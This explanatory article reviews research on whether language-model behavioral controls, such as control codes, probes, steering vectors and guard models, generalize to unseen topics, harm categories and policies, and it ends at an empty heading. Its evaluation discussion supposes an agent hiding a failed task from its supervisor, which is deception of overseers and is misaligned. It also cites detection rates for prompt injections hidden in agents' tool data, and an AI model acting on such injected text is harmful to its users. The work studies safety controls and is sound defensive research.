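# Do behavioral controls generalize beyond the categories they were trained on?

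## What is a behavioral control, and what counts as generalizing?

A behavioral control is any trained mechanism that changes or checks what a language model does. Companies that deploy chatbots and AI agents use these controls to keep a model on topic, for example, or to stop it from helping with crimes. Developers train each control on examples from a limited set of categories, but users also make requests that fit none of those categories. A control generalizes if it still works on those requests.

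A language model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The first and longest stage of its training is pretraining, in which the network practices predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, puts the number of examples at billions or trillions. As the network processes a text, each of its layers turns the input into a new list of numbers, called activations, which encode features of the text that nobody programmed in. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's outputs instead of providing example answers, rewarding the desired kind and penalizing others so that the desired kind becomes more likely.

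### The main kinds of control

A control code is a label placed before a text that specifies the topic, style or attribute a language model should produce. In *CTRL* (2019), Keskar and colleagues put such a code before each training text. An ordinary language model learns the probability of the next word given the words so far, p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁). CTRL learns p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, c), where c is the code, so a user who types "Reviews" gets a review from the first word on. CTRL has a finite list of about 50 codes. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) compared its own method with CTRL on seven topics and found no matching code for two of them, military and space.

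An attribute classifier scores whether a text has some property, such as a topic, a sentiment or harmfulness. Other software then acts on the score, for instance by blocking a message. A guard model is an attribute classifier that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes one example, Llama Guard, as a pretrained Llama model further trained to sort content by a fixed list of hazards, including defamation, privacy violations and several types of crime.

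A probe is a much smaller classifier that takes the model's activation vector h from one layer, at one position in the text, and computes σ(w·h + b). Training chooses w and b, and σ maps w·h + b to a number between 0 and 1. A linear probe has only a few thousand adjustable numbers, and it can detect a property only if activations with that property already differ from those without it along a single direction.

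Steering vectors modify the activations that probes take as input. To make one, a developer typically runs the model on two sets of texts that differ in one respect, such as hostile and friendly replies, averages the activations for each set, and takes the difference, v. Adding αv to the activations while the model runs pushes its output toward one side, with α controlling how strongly, and leaves the weights unchanged.

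Safety fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The developer trains the model on examples of the wanted behavior, such as harmful requests paired with refusals, or uses reinforcement learning to reward safe answers. Because the control changes the model itself, its effects can more easily extend to cases very different from the examples.

### Absent from the control's data, present in the model

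"Absent from training" here means absent from the control's own training data. The underlying model has usually met the concept in pretraining. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) used 500 safety examples per run to teach a small model to refuse. The model had surely already read more about insults, poisons and fraud than any safety team could write.

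Without that background, a control would be unlikely to transfer, meaning to have its intended effect on kinds of cases it never trained on. A model can't learn what a nerve agent is from 500 harassment prompts. But if pretraining has already given the model a general notion of a request meant to hurt people, a few hundred examples only need to link that notion to refusal, and the model may then refuse weapons requests too.

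CTRL is a partial exception, since Keskar and colleagues attached the codes during the main training run. The training data may well have included text about armies under some other label, but the model had no code linked to that topic.

### Four distances

A control trained on requests for help with harassment, such as how to ruin a coworker's reputation, can be tested on requests increasingly different from its training data. The mildest test puts the same request in slang, in German or inside a screenplay. Combining familiar attributes in a new way goes further. If the training data contained harassment only in chat messages, and formal emails only for harmless business requests, then a formal email asking for help with harassment would be a new combination. A request about a different harm, such as building a weapon, has none of the vocabulary of harassment and shares only the wish to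 hurt someone with the training examples.

The test farthest from training changes the situation. Suppose an agent with access to a company's files has failed at a task and could hide the failure from its supervisor. Nobody has asked for anything harmful, so a habit of refusing harmful requests doesn't obviously apply.

All of these cases can be out-of-distribution, meaning they differ systematically from the training data. But the ordering reflects human judgment, and the performance of real controls often doesn't follow it. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to detect malicious prompts, leaving out one dataset at a time and testing on it. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench, though both are sets of direct harmful requests. They caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, where the attacks are hidden in data that an agent receives from its tools.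 A probe on a smaller Qwen model caught 0% of the same set.

### Why examples never settle the rule

Goodman's "new riddle of induction" (described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* entry) explains why results like these should not be surprising. Suppose every emerald examined before some time t was green. Define "grue" as follows: a thing is grue if someone examined it before t and it is green, or if nobody did and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But the two hypotheses predict different colors for the next emerald, first examined after t.

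The mention of a time in the definition of "grue" is not enough to make the word illegitimate. A language could start from "grue" and its mirror image "bleen", and its speakers would then have to mention a time to define "green". Goodman's own solution was to favor words that are "entrenched", meaning that people have often extended them to new cases in the past, as they have with "green". Of two hypotheses with the same track record, the one stated in better entrenched words overrides the other. A hypothesis is projectible if it fits the evidence, still has cases left to examine, and conflicts only with hypotheses that others override. If two conflicting hypotheses fit equally well and nothing overrides either of them, neither is projectible.

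Like the emeralds, the harassment examples can fit more than one rule. "Refuse requests that would hurt someone" fits all of them. "Refuse requests that mention a coworker or a classmate" might fit them too, and so might some rule about short questions beginning with "how". Only cases outside the data can separate these rules. Del Pinal and colleagues borrow Goodman's term projectability for the degree to which a safety approach keeps performing as expected as test tasks move away from the training tasks. They argue that projectability depends on how firmly pretraining has established the outlook behind the training examples, which roughly corresponds to Goodman's entrenchment. But entrenchment only describes which way of extending the examples comes naturally, and a developer may have wanted a different one.

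*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) broke down the activations from one deception dataset into their main directions of variation and searched for those that would let a probe generalize to another dataset. A probe that used 8 to 15 of these directions and was trained only on the original data performed nearly as well as one trained on the target data. A rule that generalized could therefore be learned from the original data, but ordinary training had not found it. However, the search used labeled examples from the target dataset, which a developer would not have for a new category. A language model that chose directions without such examples found some of the useful ones.

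A control that learns the wrong rule can fail to act where it should (failed transfer), as the probe did on most of HarmBench. It can also act where it should not (spurious transfer), on cases that share only incidental features with its training data. Fomin's results include a clear case of this with the Enron corpus, which consists of ordinary business emails. The probe classified new Enron emails correctly 99.2% of the time when its training data included others from the corpus, but it flagged 17.4% of them as malicious when the whole corpus was left out of training. Two of the remaining datasets contain attacks embedded in emails, so the probe had probably learned to treat the email format as a sign of an attack. In fine-tuned models, spurious transfer often takes the form of refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous.

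Both errors can come from shortcut learning. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news dataset, follows Geirhos and colleagues in describing shortcut learning as reliance on rules that succeed on a benchmark but fail when the data shift.

### How to build a fair held-out test

A held-out category is a topic, harm or behavior that an experimenter removes from the control's training data and uses only for testing. The more common random split puts examples from every source into both the training and test sets, which makes the control look better than it is.

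Fomin measured by how much, using AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one:

AUROC = P(score of positive case > score of negative case), with ties counting as half.

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The Llama probe reached 0.996 when every dataset appeared on both sides of the random split, and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out. It ranked about 4 pairs in 1,000 incorrectly under the random split and 88 in 1,000 under the stricter test. Eleven of the 17 datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a feature that identified one of them as the source was enough to predict the label. A separate classifier identified the correct dataset from the same kind of activations 89.1% of the time.

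Leaving out all training examples with a given label does not remove all content of that kind, because examples with other labels can contain it too. For instance, a harassment prompt about slipping something into a roommate's drink also involves poison. Del Pinal and colleagues had two language models, Claude and Gemini, check 700 harassment prompts for chemical or biological content, and removed the 2 flagged. The test set needs checking too. One item in their chemical and biological test category asks where to buy party drugs, which a model might refuse as ordinary crime even if the control has not generalized to weapons.

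The result then needs two comparisons. The first is with the same model before the control's training. If a model refuses 70% of weapons requests after harassment training, it may have refused 65% of them already. The second is with a model trained on a broader set of examples that includes the held-out category, which shows how much improvement was achievable. The broad and narrow models should get the same number of examples. Otherwise, a difference between them could come from the number of examples rather than their breadth.

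Shared templates are harder to catch. If one team wrote all the harassment and weapons prompts with the same opening phrase, a control can respond to the phrase and appear to have generalized across harms. It helps to test on prompts from an independent source, or to train a classifier to identify a prompt's source, as Fomin did. The test should also include harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, because otherwise a control that blocks everything gets a perfect score. One prompt-injection detector in Fomin's comparison caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of benign prompts.

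Even a careful split can mislead if it changes the proportion of positive cases, because that alone can lower accuracy. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* therefore separates this effect from a real loss in the ability to tell positive cases from negative ones. AUROC does not depend on the proportion, but it also does not take into account the cutoff above which a classifier flags an input. Fomin found that the best cutoff varied widely across left-out datasets, so a probe with a respectable AUROC can still classify poorly on a new category.

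For models that write answers, the usual measure is the harm rate, which is the fraction of responses that a judge, often another language model, labels harmful. A low harm rate is good evidence only if the responses still make sense. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* gives examples of fine-tuned models producing incoherent responses, for which the safety verdicts were unreliable.

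### The share of the gain that narrow training recovers

Experiments differ in how unsafe the model was to begin with, which makes raw harm rates hard to compare. A simple yardstick puts them on one scale:

share recovered = (untrained harm rate − narrow harm rate) / (untrained harm rate − broad harm rate)

All three rates are measured on the held-out category. In an invented example, the untrained model gives harmful answers to 90% of weapons requests. The rate falls to 30% after training on harassment alone and to 10% after broad training. Narrow training therefore lowers the rate by 60 points and broad training by 80, so the share is 60/80, or 75%.

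Burns and colleagues (2023) used a ratio of the same form to study strong models that learn from a weaker model's labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes their "performance gap recovered" as the strong model's improvement over its weak teacher, divided by the improvement it would have made with correct labels. A value of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) writes the ratio in terms of reductions in error, which is closer to a reduction in harm. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) notes that the original version breaks down when the starting point is better than the supposed ceiling. For a behavioral control, this would happen if broad training left the model less safe than before.

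The share is also unreliable when broad training gains little. If broad training lowers the rate of harmful answers only from 12% to 10%, one percentage point of noise in the narrow model's rate changes the share by 50 percentage points. A high share can also leave many harmful answers. In the invented example, the narrow model gives three times as many as the broad one. The same calculation works for AUROC, with 0.5 as the starting point. In Fomin's figures, the Llama probe keeps 0.412 of a possible 0.496, or 83%, but misranks about 22 times as many pairs as a probe with the full 0.496 would.

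## Can control codes and guiding classifiers write about topics they never saw?

Control codes and guiding classifiers date mostly from 2019 to 2023. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, could continue a text fluently but did not reliably follow an instruction such as "write about sports". Researchers therefore built separate mechanisms to set the topic or tone. Topics are useful for studying transfer because an experimenter can easily leave one out of training. But several early papers only printed sample texts on new topics and reported no scores.

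### How the three best-known methods work

CTRL's codes came from structure already in its training data. Amazon reviews had one code, Wikipedia had another, and each web page had its own address as a code. *CTRL* explains that the model learned how the parts of an address relate to the text that follows, so a user could invent an address with a new date or headline and get a matching article. Users could also mix codes, such as a diet forum code with one for German translation. The paper gives examples of these results but no scores, and the invented addresses consist largely of familiar parts.

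*Plug and Play Language Models* introduces PPLM, which steers a language model as it generates text, without changing its weights. An attribute model, either a list of topic words or a single-layer classifier, scores how well the text fits the topic. Before each new word, PPLM computes a gradient, the direction of change in the stored activations that raises this score fastest. It shifts the activations slightly in that direction, usually 3 to 10 times, and then the model generates the next word. On their own, these shifts produce nonsense that scores well, so PPLM also penalizes drift from the original model's word probabilities and mixes some of those probabilities back in. PPLM needs a new word list or classifier for each new topic, so it does not solve the problem of generalizing to unseen topics.

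Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, used a small model with control codes to guide a larger model without codes. The small model computes how probable the text is under the wanted code c and under an opposite code c̄. Bayes' rule turns the two into the probability that the text fits c:

P(c | x₁ … xₜ) = P(c) P(x₁ … xₜ | c) / [P(c) P(x₁ … xₜ | c) + P(c̄) P(x₁ … xₜ | c̄)]

GeDi then reweights every candidate for the next word:

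P_new(xₜ) ∝ P_LM(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) × P(c | x₁ … xₜ)^ω

A candidate's new probability is proportional to its probability under the large model multiplied by the probability that the text fits the code once the candidate is added. The exponent ω sets how strong the control is.

Suppose the topic is space, and the large model gives "orbit" a probability of 0.01 and "market" 0.03. The code probabilities are 0.9 with "orbit" and 0.1 with "market". With ω = 1, the products are 0.009 and 0.003. If these are the only two candidates, dividing by their sum gives "orbit" 0.75 and "market" 0.25. Krause and colleagues used ω = 30 in most experiments, which would make "orbit" all but certain here. (GeDi also adjusts the code probability for text length and discards some low-scoring candidates.)

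A small model trained on movie reviews tends to write movie reviews whatever the code, but that tendency raises the probability of the same words under both codes, so comparing the codes largely cancels it out. Krause and colleagues tested this with the opening lines of 50 book chapters. When the small model wrote the continuations itself with the positive code, annotators thought 61% of them resembled movie reviews. When the same model guided GPT-2 XL, only 2% did. The guided texts also had the right tone, with positivity ratings of 3.65 out of 5 for the positive code and 1.98 for the negative one. CTRL's sentiment codes, which came from Amazon reviews, had almost no effect on the tone of its continuations (2.86 for positive and 2.90 for negative). Sentiment learned from reviews could thus transfer to fiction, but this depended on how the method used it.

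### Topics missing from the training data

For topic control, Krause and colleagues trained GeDi on AG News, a collection of news stories labeled world, sports, business or science/technology. Before each story they put a code and a topic word. The code was "true" if the word matched the story and "false" if it did not, so the small model learned to check whether a topic word fits a text. To generate text, a user sets the code to "true" and can put any word in the topic slot.

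Words such as "space", "history", "education", "cars" and "climate" guided GPT-2 XL toward text on those topics, though none of them was a training label. This worked well after short, neutral openings such as "In a shocking finding" and less well after longer prompts, which may already have set a different subject. CTRL was trained on many more topics but did poorly with control codes it had never seen.

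Krause and colleagues attribute GeDi's success to word embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents words. Pretraining gives related words similar embeddings. GeDi's small model started from a pretrained GPT-2, so it already had a useful representation of "education" before it saw any news stories. If training on four topics teaches the model to compare the topic word with the words of the story, the same comparison can work for a fifth. This account fits an observation from their sentiment experiments, where they first used "positive" as the code for negative text and "negative" for positive text, and later found that codes with the right meaning could work better. CTRL learned its codes from scratch along with everything else, so its training probably did less to make it use them as descriptions.

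But the evidence for unseen topics is thin. On the four trained topics, annotators rated the relevance of GeDi's texts between 3.45 and 4.41 out of 5, compared with 1.31 to 2.75 for GPT-2 XL alone. Krause and colleagues reported no such ratings for the new topics, and tried only topic words that the model handles as a single unit. Some of these topics were also not entirely new. Science news includes stories about spacecraft, so GeDi had probably seen text about space under the label "science". "Education" and "cars" are more convincing examples of unseen topics.

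*Attribute Alignment* (Yu, Yu and Sagae, 2021) reported a similar ability. The method runs the topic word through an unmodified GPT-2 and passes the resulting activations through a small trained network. GPT-2 can then use the network's output when generating each word. Since the network accepts the activations of any word, users can choose a topic that had no training examples. With "military" as the topic, GPT-2 continued "The issue focused on" with a sentence about whether service members should be able to opt out of serving overseas. But Yu and colleagues acknowledge that success depends largely on the topic and the prompt, and they offer only examples and limited human ratings. "Military" also overlaps with the world news in their training data.

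Zhang, Glass and He (2022) ran a proper held-out test in *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation*. They replaced control codes with commands such as "Please generate an AG news report with a sports topic." They varied the wording with a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG), a set of rules that builds sentences by choosing phrases at random. They compared two ways of using the commands. The first fine-tunes GPT-2 to continue from a command with a matching text. The second adapts FUDGE, in which a classifier reads the unfinished text and estimates the probability that the finished text will have the desired attribute. FUDGE multiplies each candidate word's base probability by this estimate, much as GeDi does. In the version for commands, the classifier estimates the probability that the text matches the command.

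Zhang and colleagues removed each AG News topic in turn from the training data and then requested it. A fine-tuned GPT-2 without any control wrote about the missing topic 0.9% of the time. The model that continued from commands alone did so 22.2% of the time and FUDGE 3.8%, though both scored above 92% on topics they had trained on. Commands therefore closed about 22% of the gap between the uncontrolled model and accuracy on trained topics, and FUDGE closed about 3%. Some failures were partial. When world news was the missing topic, a request for it could produce a sports story that mentioned several countries.

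When Zhang and colleagues added three other news datasets to the training data, excluding topics that overlapped with AG News, accuracy on the missing topic rose to 44.8% for commands alone and 7.1% for FUDGE. The extra topics gave the model more examples of how a topic word relates to a text.

FUDGE's low scores are partly due to its base model. Zhang and colleagues had also removed the missing topic from that model's fine-tuning data, and reweighting works poorly when the base model gives the right words very little probability. When they let the base model train on all four topics without labels, FUDGE's accuracy rose to 20.3%. This is weak evidence of control, because AG News has equal numbers of stories on each topic, and an uncontrolled model trained on all of them should write about the missing one roughly a quarter of the time. The 41.6% that FUDGE reached with the extra datasets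 as well is better evidence. GeDi's samples came from a GPT-2 XL without this restriction, which could already write about schools and cars.

### New combinations of familiar attributes

A control may also have been trained on every attribute in a request, but never on that combination. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Seen to Unseen*, tested this on DailyDialog-CG, a set of everyday conversations in which each reply has an emotion and a dialogue act, such as informing or questioning. They trained on 18 combinations and tested on 6 others. A classifier checked whether each generated reply had the requested emotion and act.

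A model trained with CTRL's method produced the right emotion 71.27% of the time on familiar combinations and 67.34% on new ones. For dialogue act, its accuracy fell from 43.15% to 33.50%. The dialogue model without any control produced the right act 27.82% of the time on new combinations, so CTRL's codes added less than 6 percentage points. On the same measure, PPLM reached 33.60%, FUDGE 27.21%, and ordinary fine-tuning 35.66%. Zeng and colleagues suggest that CTRL did slightly worse than fine-tuning because it had overfitted to the combinations in its training data.

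The paper's own method, DCG, lost only 0.41 points on emotion and 0.11 on dialogue act. It represents each attribute by the pretrained embedding of its name and passes all the embeddings through one shared network. The network produces vectors that DCG places before the conversation to guide a language model whose weights stay fixed. Because the network is shared, DCG processes "happiness" the same way whether it is paired with a question or a statement. CatPrompt, another method in the comparison, learns separate vectors for each attribute and joins them afterward. Its 24 combinations nearly collapsed into four clusters, one for each dialogue act, so the model barely distinguished the emotions.

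DCG also trains with a disentanglement loss, a penalty that is small only if the correct combination c makes the real reply r more probable than incorrect combinations c′ do, given the conversation d:

loss = −log [ P(r | d, c) / ( P(r | d, c) + Σ P(r | d, c′) ) ]

Without this term, accuracy on new combinations fell from 70.66% to 60.41% for emotion but only from 38.98% to 38.07% for dialogue act. The incorrect combinations are artificial and may include some held-out ones, though never as the right label for a reply. DCG's losses are also small partly because it started lower, with about 39% accuracy for dialogue act on familiar combinations, compared with CTRL's 43%.

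Harder tests removed DCG's advantage. In *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024) argued that random splits like the one in *Seen to Unseen* understate the problem because the training and test combinations resemble each other. They used four sets of reviews and left out combinations in three ways. The easiest test leaves out a single combination. A harder one leaves out half, chosen so that the pairs of attributes in training and testing differ as much as possible. The hardest keeps only enough combinations for each attribute to appear at least once. The table gives average accuracy across attributes, in percent, first on familiar combinations and then on new ones.

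| Method | One left out | Half left out | As many as possible left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 78.9 → 75.1 | 77.8 → 70.0 | 77.9 → 65.9 |
| DCG | 79.7 → 76.7 | 78.4 → 67.7 | 78.9 → 59.3 |
| FUDGE | 59.4 → 42.1 | 57.2 → 41.5 | 58.0 → 40.9 |
| PPLM | 41.1 → 40.6 | 42.3 → 39.6 | 43.1 → 40.2 |
| ChatGPT with five examples | 56.6 → 49.2 | 57.1 → 49.8 | 56.6 → 49.5 |

DCG did slightly better than CTRL when one combination was missing and clearly worse in the hardest test. PPLM's small drops in accuracy don't show that it transfers well, because its accuracy on familiar combinations was already the lowest. Zhong and colleagues also tried a training procedure that repeatedly simulates new combinations by rearranging familiar ones. It improved accuracy in most cases, but by at most 3.64%.

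Zhang and colleagues found an even larger difference between plain commands and classifier guidance. They combined topic or sentiment with text length, but never paired one of the topics or sentiments with a length during training. On AG News, the model given plain commands met both requirements 61.2% of the time with full training data and 59.3% on new combinations. FUDGE, which guides the model with a classifier, fell from 91.4% to 54.8%, and its text became much less fluent. On Yelp reviews, which tested sentiment and length, commands alone lost one point while FUDGE fell from 64.0% to 4.6%. FUDGE therefore worked better than commands on familiar combinations but worse on new ones. One possible reason is that FUDGE applies its classifier at every word, so errors on an unfamiliar command can build up as the text gets longer.

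Training on varied commands also helped both approaches handle new wording better. On hand-written commands that neither approach had seen, FUDGE met both AG News requirements 82.6% of the time after training on the grammar's commands, compared with 66.4% after training on 40 fixed templates.

### From codes to written instructions

Today a user would normally tell a chatbot what to write about. Developers fine-tune chatbots on many kinds of written instructions, which extends the idea behind the PCFG commands far beyond news topics. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) and *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026), two papers on newer controls, use short instructions such as "Write about sports" or "Respond humorously" as the baseline that a more elaborate method should beat. Other controls now use written descriptions too, including guard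 models that take a written policy and systems that generate steering vectors from a description.

*Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (2024) compared prompting with the older methods on instruction-following models. Prompting met the requirements more often and produced more fluent text, but it worked less well on small models such as GPT-2. For topic and sentiment, the best methods came close to human writers.

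A more recent comparison seems to contradict this. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2025) ran 12 systems on the same prompts and scored them with the same classifiers. On topic control, GeDi scored 84.0%, PPLM 72.1% and CTRL 40.6%. Llama 2 70B, given only a written instruction, scored 55.6%. In five of eight comparisons with scores from earlier papers, the new score was lower, and one sentiment method's score fell from 95.4% to 50.5%.

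But the ranking is weak evidence about current chatbots, because the only two prompted models, Llama 2 and Falcon 40B, date from 2023. All three topic classifiers were trained on AG News, as GeDi was, which probably favored GeDi's version of what counts as "World" or "Business". PPLM had no suitable classifier or word list for three of the four topics, so its score covers only science and technology, the easiest topic for every system. The study also did not test transfer to new topics, since all four were familiar. Such a test would be hard to build for a current chatbot, because its training data cover almost any topic an experimenter could name.

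Combining controls is still a practical concern. *From Instruction to Output* (2026), a review of prompting, concludes that instructions control single qualities such as formality well, but that asking for a particular formality, sentiment and persona at once often produces text that matches one better than the others. Topic and sentiment seem to interfere with each other less. In Lorandi and Belz's tests, Llama 2 got the sentiment right 87.6% of the time, the topic 55.7%, and both 48.4%. If the two kinds of failure were independent, it would get both right 48.8% of the time, so combining the requests barely reduced accuracy. Precise structural requirements were harder in the 2024 comparison, where some methods never produced a text with exactly two verbs.

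## Do safety classifiers recognize harms missing from their training data?

Guard models, which recognize unsafe text, come in two main designs. One learns a fixed list of harms from labeled examples. The other takes a written policy as input each time it runs, so in principle it can enforce a rule that nobody had thought of when it was trained.

### Guards with a fixed list

To build a guard of the first kind, a developer lists harms such as violence and fraud, collects prompts for each harm along with harmless ones, labels them, and trains a model to predict the labels. Two well-known guards, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, have 14 and 6 categories of harm, respectively. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Llama Guard's users can exempt a category, but that structural changes to the list require retraining.

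Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, describe a small guard called LEG. A pretrained language model first turns the words of a prompt into vectors h₁ … hₙ. LEG combines them into one vector, v, giving more weight to the words that matter most for the decision:

v = α₁h₁ + … + αₙhₙ, where αᵢ is proportional to exp(w·hᵢ + b)

A linear classifier then turns v into a probability that the prompt is unsafe. A second classifier marks the words that make it unsafe, so a reviewer can see the reason. In "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data", it would mark "hack" and "steal personal data".

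LEG outputs only "safe" or "unsafe". It could therefore transfer to a new kind of harm, because it doesn't need a category for that harm to label it unsafe.

### Four topics removed from LEG's training

Islam and Surdeanu tested this on WildGuardMix, a dataset that labels unsafe prompts by topic. They removed all examples of four randomly chosen topics from the training data and retrained the guard, LEG. The table gives F1 scores in percent, which combine precision P (the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe) and recall R (the share of unsafe prompts that are flagged): F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

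| Topic | Trained on all topics | Four topics removed |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| False or misleading information | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

LEG's F1 score barely fell on three topics but dropped 25 points on copyright, to 62.2%. LEG may have missed more copyright violations than that score suggests. If each topic's score covers only unsafe prompts, which seems likely given how WildGuardMix assigns topics, false alarms are impossible and precision is always 1. An F1 of 62.2% would then mean that LEG caught about 45% of the copyright violations, down from 77%.

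The three good results are also weaker evidence of generalization than they look. Removing "disseminating false or misleading information" left a similar topic, "causing material harm by disseminating misinformation", in the training data. The training data also includes topics closely related to fraud, such as cyberattacks. A guard could do well on missing topics by flagging more prompts overall, and Islam and Surdeanu report no false-alarm rate for the retrained version. With all topics in its training data, the same model flagged 5.6% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

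The largest version of LEG also scored lower when it was trained on a different dataset from the one it was tested on. It scored 87.7% on WildGuardMix after training on it, but 79.0% after training on AEGIS2.0, another safety dataset, and 67.5% after training on ToxicChat. These datasets differ in wording, sources and labeling rules as well as topics.

### Why copyright transferred worst

Training a safety classifier on violence and hate speech doesn't teach it the facts it needs to recognize copyright violations. A request for help with hurting someone usually mentions the harm, but a request for the full text of a novel doesn't, and it's fine if the novel is from 1850. Whether a request for text violates copyright depends on how much the user wants and on facts outside the prompt, such as who owns the work and when the author died.

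LEG's word-labeling results fit this explanation. Even when copyright was in the training data, LEG's F1 for marking the unsafe words in copyright prompts was only 47.7%, the lowest of 14 topics, and the next lowest was 67.6%, for violence. LEG's training also adds a penalty for mistakes on words that appear mostly in unsafe prompts, like "kill", and copyright requests probably contain few such words.

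Islam and Surdeanu conclude that LEG learns the meaning of unsafe behavior rather than words specific to a topic, but another of their tests suggests that individual words still matter a lot. When they hid the three words that LEG rated most unsafe in each prompt, its F1 fell from 87.1% to 77.0% on WildGuardMix, and the F1 of a version trained and tested on AEGIS2.0 fell from 86.5% to 40.4%. However, hiding these words can also hide the prompt's meaning, as a human reader would find if "kill" were hidden in "how to kill someone".

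Copyright was the only legal topic among the four, so the experiment can't show whether it transferred badly because it depends on law or because nothing similar remained in the training data. Removing the privacy topics, which also depend on law and consent, would have helped separate the two explanations.

### Guards that read a policy

A guard of the second kind receives the rules together with the content. *SingGuard* (2026), by a team at Ant Group, describes one for text and images. In its slow mode it works as follows:

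1. It receives the content and a list of active rules, r₁ … rₙ, in ordinary language.
2. It summarizes the content.
3. It goes through the rules and marks each as hit, not hit or not applicable, citing evidence from the content.
4. If a rule is hit, it answers "unsafe" and names the rule. It answers "safe" only after checking every rule.

An operator can add a new rule, such as one about financial advice, to a safety classifier's prompt, but SingGuard argues that the classifier may not follow it. A classifier whose training data always labeled weapons unsafe can learn to link weapons directly to that label and ignore the rules.

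To break this link, the team showed the model the same content under different policies and recomputed the correct label each time. The label changed when they added an exemption that covered an unsafe example or widened a rule to include a safe one. They also varied the order, length, titles and wording of the rules, and had a language model write new ones about subjects such as sports and law. On a test with changing rules, SingGuard's accuracy was 74.15%, compared with 64.65% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model. However, the team built the test and training rules in much the same way, using language models to propose matching and non-matching rules for each example, so rules written by a company's lawyers could be harder.

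### New image categories, with help

In *SAFEVISION*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested the image guard SafeVision on eight categories that they describe as missing from its training data: alcohol, bloody images, bullying, cocaine, fire, guns, gambling and cults. For each category, SafeVision received a written policy and four text demonstrations. It did about as well as two general models, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-26B, and much better than two specialized guards, LLaVAGuard and Llama Guard 3, which received the same policies and demonstrations.

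This is adaptation rather than unaided transfer, since someone had already identified each new harm, defined it and written examples. Gambling and cults are better tests than guns, cocaine and fire, which the original categories may already have covered. SafeVision's training data had a category for weapons and substance abuse, which would seem to include guns and cocaine, and another for disasters and emergencies, which could include fire.

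The result still matters because specialized training often damages a model's ability to follow new definitions. Xu and colleagues credit the result to their training data, which paired each image with six different questions and answers instead of a single verdict. The model's size also mattered. The version with 8 billion weights improved with up to four demonstrations and got worse with more. The version with 2 billion kept using its old categories even when the prompt defined new ones.

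### Training on a single policy

Piao and colleagues studied how a guard model trained under one policy performs under another. They edited 62 unsafe images to remove only the offending detail from each, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labeled all the images under five policies, which range from L1, which allows every image, to L5, which prohibits even a kiss and makes 59% of the images unsafe.

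Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model that reads images and text, was trained in two ways: supervised training on given answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. The table shows accuracy for policy L1 and F1 scores for the other policies, all in percent.

| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Supervised, L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
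| Reinforcement learning, L1 | 50.0 | 20.6 | 35.0 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| Supervised, L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, L5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

After supervised training on L1, the model called every image safe under every policy. Reinforcement learning on L1 avoided this, but mostly because it changed the model so little. The model still flagged half the images under a policy that allows all of them, and its other scores stayed close to what they were before training.

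L1 is also an unusual training policy because the correct answer is always "safe", so a model can get it right without reading anything. Supervised training on L5, where both answers occur, raised the L5 score by 14 points and lowered none of the others by more than 7. The high scores under L5 also need some care, because a guard that called every image unsafe would get an F1 of about 74%, higher than any model in the table except the one with supervised training on L5.

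A second comparison gives better evidence for reinforcement learning. The untrained model scored 57.1% on the benchmark that matches the training data and 41.7% on UnsafeBench, which comes from a different source. QwenGuard-7B, a guard with supervised training, scored 84.6% and 43.6%. Reinforcement learning on the same data gave 71.8% and 62.4%, a smaller gain on the first benchmark but a much larger one on UnsafeBench. It also preserved general abilities that QwenGuard had lost. For example, when asked how many cars were approaching in a photo, QwenGuard responded with a safety assessment.

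Neither method made the model better at switching between policies. Averaged over all five policies, the untrained model scored 48.7%, the reinforcement learning model 45.6% and QwenGuard 32.8%. Training on edited pairs of images brought the score to 49.4%, only 0.7 points above the untrained model.

### New policies in new formats

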